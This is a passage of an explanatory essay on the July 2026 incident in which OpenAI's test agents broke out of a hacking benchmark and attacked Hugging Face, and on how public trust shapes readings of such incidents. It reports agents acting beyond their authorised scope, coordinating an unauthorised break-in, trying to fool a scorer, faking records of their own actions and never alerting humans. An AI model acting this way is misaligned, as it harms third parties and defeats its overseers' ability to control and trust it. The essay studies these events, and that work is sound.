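# How the public explains the first serious AI incidents when trust is low

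## What happened in 2026, and why it could be explained in several ways

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The break-in is the best documented AI incident of 2026. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts without permission in a way that could have caused harm. People who heard about the break-in had to decide whether it was a case of a machine out of control, a careless company, a crime or an advertisement. Nearly all the facts they had came from the companies involved. Psychologists had long studied how people reach such judgements and how distrust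 affects them.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 test tasks that measures hacking skill. In each task, the agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

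From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Three outside investigators from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Some assigned tasks, others specialised, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI accepted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the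 others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took login credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. According to Elastic, a security software firm, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was solutions to hacking challenges in five datasets. The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a mode that only simulates the result.

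OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues say the agents mainly wanted clues about how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they hardly needed solutions. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and most of their effort went into fooling it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI system did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. The motives also overlapped heavily, since 89 of the same 100 agents were looking for solutions or records too. The two accounts differ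 more in emphasis than in substance, and OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents preoccupied with the scorer. The agents gained nothing from the whole campaign, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym never checked how they had obtained the flag.

In transcripts that include the running notes a model writes to itself as it works, many agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment, and nearly all of them carried on. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The transcripts count against an early interpretation by Forlini, who in late July took Hugging Face's evidence to mean that the models did not know they were hacking and were simply completing a task. Wijk and colleagues found that only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

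After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, searched its own test records and found similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three at the end of July, and Anthropic described a fourth in September. In all four, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic was most worried by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with the same model, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)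 notes. Meta also disclosed an incident of its own.

### Six explanations

An incident is ambiguous when its known facts fit more than one explanation. The Hugging Face break-in was very ambiguous at first. Five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model powered the system. It might have been a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had broken, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. On those facts, the obvious suspect was a human criminal. OpenAI's admission changed the suspect, but several explanations still fit the facts.

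| Explanation | Claim | The Hugging Face break-in on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The AI did something its makers neither intended nor were able to prevent at the time | Agents abandoned their test, organised themselves and attacked a company nobody had told them to touch, while OpenAI knew nothing of it |
| Negligence | The people in charge failed to take precautions they should have taken | OpenAI ran capable hacking agents with reduced safeguards and missed weeks of warning signs |
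| Misuse | A person deliberately used the AI to do harm | A criminal, or somebody inside OpenAI, aimed the agents at Hugging Face |
| Ordinary fault | The software did what it was built or told to do, and nothing new happened | OpenAI told hacking software to hack, left a gap in the fence, and the software went through it |
| Publicity stunt | The company staged or exaggerated the incident to make its product look powerful | OpenAI arranged the break-in, or inflated a modest one, to advertise its unreleased model |
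| Hidden plot | A group secretly caused the incident, or is using a false account of it, for an undisclosed purpose | Opponents of freely downloadable AI models engineered or misdescribed the attack to get such models banned |

Well-informed people disagreed about which row of this table applied. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, published the week of OpenAI's announcement, included two of them. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had decided to switch the safeguards off and that the system had followed its prompt. He thought talk of an AI acting alone drew some criticism away from the company. His account combines a negligence explanation with an ordinary-fault explanation.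 The blogger ndurner made a similar argument in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, citing Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who called the press coverage abysmal.

### Which explanations can be true together

Negligence can accompany almost any of the other five explanations, because it is a claim about what people ought to have done, while the others are claims about how the event happened. For example, a criminal can misuse a system that its owner left unguarded, and an ordinary fault can be inexcusable.

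It fits loss of control especially well because of the words "at the time". OpenAI could not have stopped the attack once it was under way, because it did not know about it, but it had chances earlier. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool then raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using a message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the June episode.

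Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came out of a later round of tests. OpenAI acted on 5 July, after a second alarm. It shut down the affected service and rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The more serious failure is that the people who led the July response did not grasp what their colleagues had already seen, that agents meant to be separate were working together. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, summarised the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its makers want) as much as of security. Both explanations hold on the published facts, so accepting one is no reason to reject the other.

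The publicity-stunt explanation also combines with others, but only in its weaker form. A company can exaggerate a real loss of control or describe an ordinary fault as a historic event, but it cannot both stage an attack and lose control of it.

### Which explanations compete, and what would separate them

Misuse, a staged stunt and a plot that caused the attack all require someone who told the agents to attack Hugging Face or arranged things so that they would. Loss of control and ordinary fault do not, so a human instruction in the agents' prompts or transcripts would separate the two groups.

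Wijk and colleagues looked at about 1,300 transcripts. The original instructions were ExploitGym tasks, which told each agent to use only the intended flaw. The agents became interested in Hugging Face on their own, when one noticed a restricted dataset there that might be useful and asked the others whether anybody had a login. The investigators estimated from a random sample of 100 messages that well over 95% of the relevant traffic on the board came from agents whose transcripts they held, so it is unlikely that a human was posting orders there. This is good evidence, but its weakness is that OpenAI selected and supplied the transcripts. The company also has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

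If an instruction did turn up, people could distinguish misuse, a stunt and a plot only by knowing who gave it and why. It would be misuse if a thief gave it to get data, a stunt if a marketing department gave it to get attention, and a plot if someone gave it for a purpose that nobody has admitted to.

Hugging Face's own records also provide a way to test, without OpenAI's prompts, whether OpenAI lost control of its agents or staged a stunt. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice before it knew who was responsible. By OpenAI's account, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. If the attack was staged, either Hugging Face was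 an accomplice or OpenAI knowingly committed a crime against a company it did business with. Evidence that OpenAI's staff knew of the attack before 19 July would strongly support staging, but none has appeared. *A big week for AI denialism*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, dismissed the marketing theory on similar grounds, arguing that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved.

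Exaggeration is harder to exclude. OpenAI's first statement described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), which reads a little like a product announcement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the statement PR first and "a mea culpa second". His complaint is about the wording and would stand even if every fact in the statement were true. Exaggeration can be tested by comparing the company's description with outside measurements. Here the outside investigators counted some 700 attacking agents, where OpenAI had given no number. If OpenAI had exaggerated, we would expect outside measurements to show a smaller event than the one it described.

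The dispute between loss of control and ordinary fault is partly about facts and partly about words. Cools had a point that OpenAI had asked for hacking, since the prompts, according to NPR, called for "complex attack paths". But the explanations differ on whether the agents went beyond their instructions. Permission to attack outside companies would favour ordinary fault, while a ban would favour loss of control. The instructions confined the agents to one flaw in one target, and the agents' own notes show that many registered the limit, so they did not do what they were told. It is less clear whether they did what they were built to do. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs. Nobody designed the behaviour, but training strengthened it. AI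 systems have long cheated on tests, and OpenAI points to examples from a decade ago, but there was no known precedent for hundreds of agents organising themselves into an unauthorised attack on another company. A defender of the ordinary-fault explanation can still say that the fault was familiar and only its scale was new. That part of the dispute is about words, and further facts about July would not settle it.

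People who suspected a hidden plot could point to a motive. While the attacker was still unknown, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, the kind Hugging Face promotes. A motive makes a plot conceivable but is not evidence that one took place. Distinguishing a plot from loss of control would require proof that the supposed planners knew of the attack in advance or communicated about it. The outcome also poorly suited such a plan. The attacking models belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed, while Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open Chinese model after commercial ones had refused much of the work. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said publicly that the episode had strengthened his belief in open access. One can always enlarge the plot to include Hugging Face,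 but the explanation would then fit any evidence and could not be tested against the others.

### Why a bridge collapse is less ambiguous

AI incidents differ from bridge collapses in four ways. When a bridge falls, the wreckage lies in the open, and independent engineers can cut samples from the steel. If they suspect a particular weld, they can load a similar one until it breaks. They also don't have to consider whether the bridge was trying to achieve something.

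OpenAI holds most of the evidence. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's announcement, others in the industry were still pressing for basic details. Hugging Face could tell from its log of more than 17,000 events what the attackers did on its servers, but not who had sent them or why. OpenAI had the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues worked within limits that OpenAI had set and could not question the research model at the centre of the case.

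The agents had also tampered with the evidence, a problem that structural engineers don't face. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found places where an agent had faked the record of its own actions. These were small, obvious attempts, and the investigators might have missed subtler ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. One researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

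A second difficulty is that these systems seem to act intentionally. The agents wrote down what read like reasons, as when one noted: "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is uncertain how far such text reflects what actually produced the behaviour, but it is very hard to read that note without picturing someone who was tempted and gave in.

Anthropic had to correct its first explanation of its own incidents. In July it concluded that they were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had attacked real companies believing they were part of a simulation. It based this on Claude's notes, which repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew the conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Claude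 Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but attacked much as before. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now speaks of biased reasoning and recklessness, so its explanation of the same events has moved from something near ordinary fault to something near loss of control.

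Those experiments also show why rerunning an AI incident is less conclusive than retesting a weld. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same position can act differently. One reassuring fact in Anthropic's July account was that an internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When researchers restarted that model from the same stage, it went on attacking in most of the new runs, and Anthropic now thinks the restraint may have been luck. Small changes in the setting also matter. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A safe test also has to be a simulation, so a model that treats its surroundings as simulated is correct, and its behaviour may reveal little about what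 it would do to a real target.

Outsiders cannot rerun the Hugging Face attack, even imperfectly. OpenAI has shut down the research model and moved it to restricted storage. Having one copy of the model would not be enough either, because the attack grew out of chance encounters among about 1,200 agents, beginning with a single request for help that others happened to find.

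## Trust: what it is, how low it is, and how it changes the reading of a report

Outsiders' beliefs about the attack on Hugging Face depend heavily on whether they trust what OpenAI says. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot check. It affects both whether people believe a company's announcement and what they think the announcement is evidence of.

### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

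*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from the ability to predict what someone will do. An employee may know for certain that a manager punishes people who bring bad news, but that knowledge makes the employee less willing to bring any. Similarly, a reader can feel sure that an AI company will protect its own interests and trust it less for that reason.

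Distrust is the expectation that someone will mislead or harm you, not merely the absence of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person can also neither trust nor distrust someone. Many people who read about the break-in had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and had no reason to trust or distrust it. When a company makes an announcement, people who merely lack trust in the company learn little from it, while people who distrust the company may become more inclined to believe the opposite.

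Trust and distrust are attitudes, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or company being judged. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate is mostly about trust, which pollsters can easily measure, when people need to know who is trustworthy. That is much harder to find out, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. Her examples of misplaced trust and distrust are the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and that she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. Low trust in AI companies is therefore a mistake only if the companies deserve more.

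O'Neill also distinguishes an attitude towards a type of person from a judgement about a particular case. Someone may have little trust in bank managers in general but a lot in their own. A survey about the leaders of AI companies therefore cannot show whether a respondent believed OpenAI's account of what happened in July. A person can also reasonably accept one claim from a company and reject the next.

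### Doubting ability and doubting honesty

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three judgements about the other party: whether it has the skills for the task (ability), whether it will act in the interests of the person relying on it (benevolence), and whether it keeps to principles that this person finds acceptable, such as honesty (integrity). People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most when they know nothing about the other party. The model concerned one person's trust in another at work, so applying it to the public and a company stretches it somewhat. But philosophers who study distrust have identified similar components. Jason D'Cruz, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks people withdraw from those they see as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity.

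Two people can both distrust OpenAI and explain the break-in in opposite ways, depending on which of these judgements has gone against the company. A reader who doubts its ability can easily believe that it lost control of its agents, and the alarm that staff dismissed in June fits this view. Such a reader will tend to explain the break-in as loss of control or negligence, and will take OpenAI's announcement as a confession.

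A reader who doubts OpenAI's integrity has reason to doubt the announcement itself, because the company might have exaggerated the event or staged it. Staging it would require several hundred agents to break into another company's servers on cue, without anyone leaving a trace of the order, so the more highly this reader rates OpenAI's ability, the more plausible staging becomes. A reader who thinks OpenAI is both dishonest and inept should find exaggeration easy to believe but staging hard to believe.

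A reader who doubts the company's benevolence, meaning its concern for other people, may think it understood the danger of running hacking agents with reduced safeguards and accepted it. That is still negligence, but worse than an oversight. A reader who also attributes hidden aims to the company is close to the hidden-plot explanation. All these links follow from the definitions and the facts of the case, and testing them would take a survey that measured the three judgements separately.

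Pollsters have seldom separated trust in ability from trust in intentions or honesty. In September 2026, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked British respondents about companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. This question is about ability, although it combines loss of control with misuse. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies and left respondents to decide whether "trustworthy" meant skilled, well-meaning or honest. Academic researchers have been no more precise. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the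 papers focused on trust, and its meaning ranged from the reliability of a system to faith in the institutions behind it.

### How low trust stood in 2026

The clearest figures on trust in the people who run AI companies come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults that the university published on 30 September. Three per cent had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. So 74% had little or no trust about two months after the break-in became public. However, the scale runs only from a lot of trust to none, so it doesn't distinguish active distrust from a lack of trust. A person who answers "none" may expect the leaders to lie, or may simply see no reason to rely on strangers.

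An older question comes closer to measuring distrust because it was about motives. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and asked whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to "Give themselves more power", and the same share said yes to replacing human workers. But 71% also said yes to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making people's tasks easier. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and science (78 + 71 − 100), so about half the public or more see wanting power as one motive among several. This is mainly evidence that people doubt the companies' benevolence, since a company can want power and still tell the truth about an incident.

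Trust in businesses in general is little higher. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports a survey with Bentley University in which 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The question covered every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it doesn't specifically measure trust in the companies that build the models. The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and 41% of them had no trust at all. An August poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 by the broadcaster CNBC found similarly low trust in individual executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives listed, at 35%.

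People can express more trust when the question is narrower. The consultancy EY (2026) found that 43% of its British respondents trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively, and 41% trusted governments to do so. Scepticism was often highest among the people who used AI most, so unfamiliarity does not explain it well. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, but far more disliked tobacco and gambling firms.

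Trust in government is not obviously higher. In the CBS News survey, 67% of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI was used appropriately. Under a Republican administration, 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans took this view. The answers do not show whether respondents doubted the government's competence, its independence from the industry or its interest in the subject. Many of those who doubt the government still want it to do more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said it had done too little to regulate AI.

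These attitudes are older than the incidents. CBS News carried out its survey two months before the break-in. When Altman and Elon Musk were calling for governments to set up AI regulators, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons expected technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14% were confident that current and future British governments could regulate it effectively. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, describes trust in companies and governments as low to middling. Most people who heard OpenAI's announcement in July already had a view of such companies.

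Trust in companies and confidence in AI can also move in opposite directions. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions sometimes acts as a substitute for confidence in AI systems, but among Republicans in 2026 it did not. Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Republicans with confidence in AI to act in the public interest had risen from 45% in late 2024 to 56%, while the Democratic share fell from 56% to 44%. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults from an online panel that people join by choice, between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Because of this sampling method and the different periods the two comparisons cover, the size of the contrast is uncertain. The contrast is still a reason not to treat a figure on "trust in AI" as a figure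 on trust in OpenAI.

There is also no obvious messenger whom most people would believe instead. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans had net positive trust only in themselves (16 points), their family members (seven) and their friends (five). Every other entity on the list had a negative score, including the news organisations through which most people learn of an AI incident.

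### One announcement, two readers

A small calculation shows how distrust can change the meaning of a report. Suppose two readers have heard rumours about an AI company, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that it lost control of its agents. The company then announces that it did. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and different ones would give different results.

How far each reader should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a reader multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio:

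odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The trusting reader thinks a company that had lost control would announce it with probability 0.6, since some companies would keep quiet. If the company had not lost control, the reader thinks the probability of such an announcement would be 0.05. The announcement is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 times as likely if the company lost control than if it didn't. Even odds become 12 to 1, and the reader's probability that the company lost control rises from 50% to 92%.

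The distrusting reader thinks this company would usually hide a real loss of control, and puts the probability of an announcement after one at 0.3. If there had been no loss of control, the reader thinks the company might well invent or inflate one to advertise how powerful its product is, and puts the probability of an announcement at 0.4. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so the announcement lowers the reader's probability that control was lost from 50% to 43%, even though the admission is embarrassing for the company. Suspicion that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products is common even inside the industry. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, written for people who work in AI, blames leading AI companies for much of the hype about AI's danger and attributes it to a wish to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful.

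A third reader who neither trusts nor distrusts the company might think an announcement equally probable either way. The ratio would then be 1 and the probability would stay at 50%. In this model, a reader who lacks trust without distrusting the company learns nothing from the announcement, while one who distrusts it has a ratio below 1 and treats the announcement as evidence against its own claim.

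Now suppose another party investigates and confirms the announcement. If both readers think this party is independent and nine times as likely to confirm a real loss of control as a false one, each multiplies the odds by 9. The last column of the table is for a distrusting reader who suspects the other party of colluding with the company and therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

| What has happened | Trusting reader | Distrusting reader | Distrusting reader who suspects collusion |
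|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The company announces a loss of control | 92% | 43% | 43% |
| Another party confirms it | 99% | 87% | 53% |

Independent confirmation moves the distrusting reader by 44 points, far more than anything the company said. It narrows the gap between the two readers from 49 points to 12, but only because strong evidence pushes both towards 100%. They still disagree about the company. The trusting reader's odds were 16 times the distrusting reader's after the announcement (12 against 0.75) and are still 16 times as high after the confirmation (108 against 6.75), because the confirmation multiplied both readers' odds by nine.

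Even a slight suspicion of collusion can weaken a confirmation substantially. Suppose an honest investigator would confirm a real loss of control with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, so that a confirmation is 9 times as likely when the loss of control is real as when it is not. Suppose also that a colluding investigator would confirm with probability 0.9 in either case. If the reader sees a 10% chance of collusion, the ratio falls from 9 to 5. At 25% it is 3, and at about 62% it is 1.5. Adding more investigators of the same kind may not help, since a reader who thinks the company has captured one will probably suspect the others as well.

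Doubt about ability, by contrast, affects what the reader believed before the announcement, but need not affect how the reader interprets it. Someone who thinks the company is careless but honest might start with a 70% chance that there was a loss of control. With the trusting reader's ratio of 12, this person ends at 97%. Someone who doubts both the company's ability and its honesty also starts at 70%, but uses the ratio of 0.75 and falls to 64%. All three sceptics could have told Quinnipiac that they had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet after the same announcement they are at 97%, 64% and 43%.

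### When it is rational to move apart

Two people can hear the same news and change their beliefs in opposite directions, and psychologists have often treated this as a sign of bias. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, the cognitive scientists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when that conclusion is justified. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how different facts make one another more or less probable.

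If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, because they multiply their odds by the same number. If that number is above 1, both become more confident in the hypothesis, even if one starts at 10% and the other at 90%. They can move apart when the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about. Jern, Chang and Kemp applied this analysis to several earlier studies of polarisation. In an experiment of their own, people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions it predicted.

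In the example above, the further fact is whether the company is honest. The two readers can reach their different numbers from the same assumptions about how companies behave. Suppose both agree that an honest company announces a real loss of control with probability 0.64 and never announces a false one, while a dishonest company announces a real one with probability 0.21 and a false one with probability 0.5. They disagree only about how likely this company is to be honest. The trusting reader puts the chance at 90%, and the distrusting reader puts it at 20%.

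For the distrusting reader, the probability of an announcement after a real loss of control is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.3. After a false one, it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For the trusting reader, the same calculations give about 0.6 and 0.05. Both readers can therefore reason correctly from the same assumptions about how companies behave and still end up 49 points apart. If one of them is wrong, the mistake is in their starting level of trust (90% or 20%), which should depend on the company's record.

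The model can also be used to spot poor reasoning. If an announcement lowers a reader's probability that there was a real loss of control, silence has to raise it. The distrusting reader gives silence a probability of 0.7 if the event was real and 0.6 if it was not, so silence would move this reader from 50% to 54%. Silence would reassure the trusting reader, whose probability would fall to 30%. A reader who takes the announcement as a sign of a stunt, and would also have taken silence as a sign that nothing had happened, is being inconsistent, because no assignment of probabilities supports both inferences. Somebody who dismissed OpenAI's statement in July could fairly be asked what they would have believed if the company had said nothing.

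### What the model leaves out

The calculation has only two possibilities, a real loss of control and everything else. A reader who becomes less convinced of a loss of control might instead suspect an ordinary fault, a crime or a stunt, and each calls for a very different response from the company. The calculation also treats the announcement as a single signal, although OpenAI's statements contained dates, numbers and technical details that other people could compare with Hugging Face's records. A lie with many checkable details is riskier to tell, so a detailed statement should usually have a higher likelihood ratio than a vague one from the same source.

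People also do not think in such numbers, and they have reasons other than accuracy for believing things. An investor in an AI company, a laid-off illustrator and a supporter of open models may each prefer one explanation of the break-in to the others. Changing the model's inputs can represent the effect of a preference, but it cannot show whether the preference or the evidence came first. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed that people whose beliefs diverge may be reasoning correctly, and that participants in an experiment often changed their beliefs in the right direction, but neither result establishes that a particular person's distrust of OpenAI rests on good evidence.

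The readers in the table revise only their view of the incident, but real people also revise their view of the company. If the distrusting reader eventually accepted proof that the loss of control was real, their probability that the company is honest should rise from 20% to 43%, because under the shared assumptions an honest company is about three times as likely as a dishonest one to announce a real event. If it turned out that the company had invented the event, that probability should fall to zero, because under these assumptions an honest company never does that.

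### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The last pair of numbers resembles a well-known claim by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people lose trust far more easily than they gain it. He described a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant near their homes, and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust. The bad news had much larger effects than the good news. One piece of good news stood out, the creation of a local board with legal authority to shut the plant down.

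Slovic gave several reasons. Harmful events are visible and definite, while safe operation mostly consists of nothing happening. People give bad news more weight than good news and tend to find its sources more credible. Distrust also sustains itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret what they do hear in light of their distrust. O'Neill makes a point similar to Slovic's first when she notes that commentators treat trustworthy conduct as normal and therefore not worth reporting.

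The calculation gives another reason, which requires no bias. A single proven fabrication is very informative because honest companies hardly ever fabricate incidents, whereas both honest and dishonest companies tell the truth much of the time. How much more trust a reader would lose from a proven fabrication than gain from a proven truth depends on how much they had to begin with. For the trusting reader, proof that the announcement was true would raise the probability that the company is honest from 90% to 96%, and proof that it was false would lower it to zero. For the distrusting reader, the probability would rise from 20% to 43% or fall to zero, so the possible gain is slightly larger than the possible loss.

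Slovic's study could not separate the effect of bad news from the effect of the students' existing views of nuclear power. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist, Murray and Tragesser found that prior attitudes affected how people took in new information about the managers of a hazard. If most people in a study start with a poor opinion of an industry, bad news will seem to have special force, even though much of its effect comes from matching what they already believed.

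Poortinga and Pidgeon tested the two accounts against each other in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). They asked 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified food, how various events would affect their trust. Overall, bad news affected trust more than good news did, as Slovic had found. But people with clearly positive or clearly negative views of the food mostly interpreted events to fit those views. The asymmetry seems to be real for people in between, who were still affected more by bad news than by good.

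This differs from the calculation, where the distrusting reader had slightly more to gain than to lose, because the reader in the calculation has accepted proof. When good news about a company comes from the company, or from people who might be its friends, someone who distrusts the company can reject the news and keep the distrust. The 20% would only rise if the confirmation came from someone the reader did not suspect.

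Gallup's figures don't clearly show whether trust in AI is lost faster than it is gained. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose gradually for two years, then fell four points in one year. But it was still somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, and nothing links the drop to a particular event. The research suggests looking separately at people with different levels of trust. The 45% in Quinnipiac's poll who had no trust at all are likely to see the next incident as further reason for distrust, and to discount any reassurance from the company involved. Bad news could change opinion more among the 50% who answered "some" or "not so much".

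## Blame: how people divide it between the machine, its maker and its user

Someone who accepts OpenAI's account of the July break-in still has to decide whose fault it was. The agents carried out the attack, OpenAI built them and ran the test, and some of its staff let testing continue after an alarm in June. Many other AI incidents also involve a user who asked the system for something. Psychologists have studied how people divide blame, mostly by asking them to judge invented stories. The results give only limited support to the common assumption that any blame people put on the machine reduces the blame they put on the company.

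### Cause, blame and liability

The party that causes an accident may not be the one to blame for it or the one legally liable for it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but is not to blame for it. The brake manufacturer may have to pay for the damage even if it was careful, because many legal systems make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. *Blame* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) describes blame as a kind of response to something bad about a person or their behaviour, which may be a belief, an emotion or a sanction. Experiments on AI mostly measure the belief, a moral judgement that an agent is at fault for an event.

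Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, note that the law requires a defendant's conduct to be a "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. Too many things pass this test. The break-in would not have happened without OpenAI, but it might also not have happened if Hugging Face had not hosted a dataset that drew the agents to it. Courts often choose among such causes by common sense, so ordinary people's judgements have some bearing on cases such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI. An AI agent can cause harm, but nobody can sue it, and people disagree about whether it can be to blame.

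### How people arrive at blame

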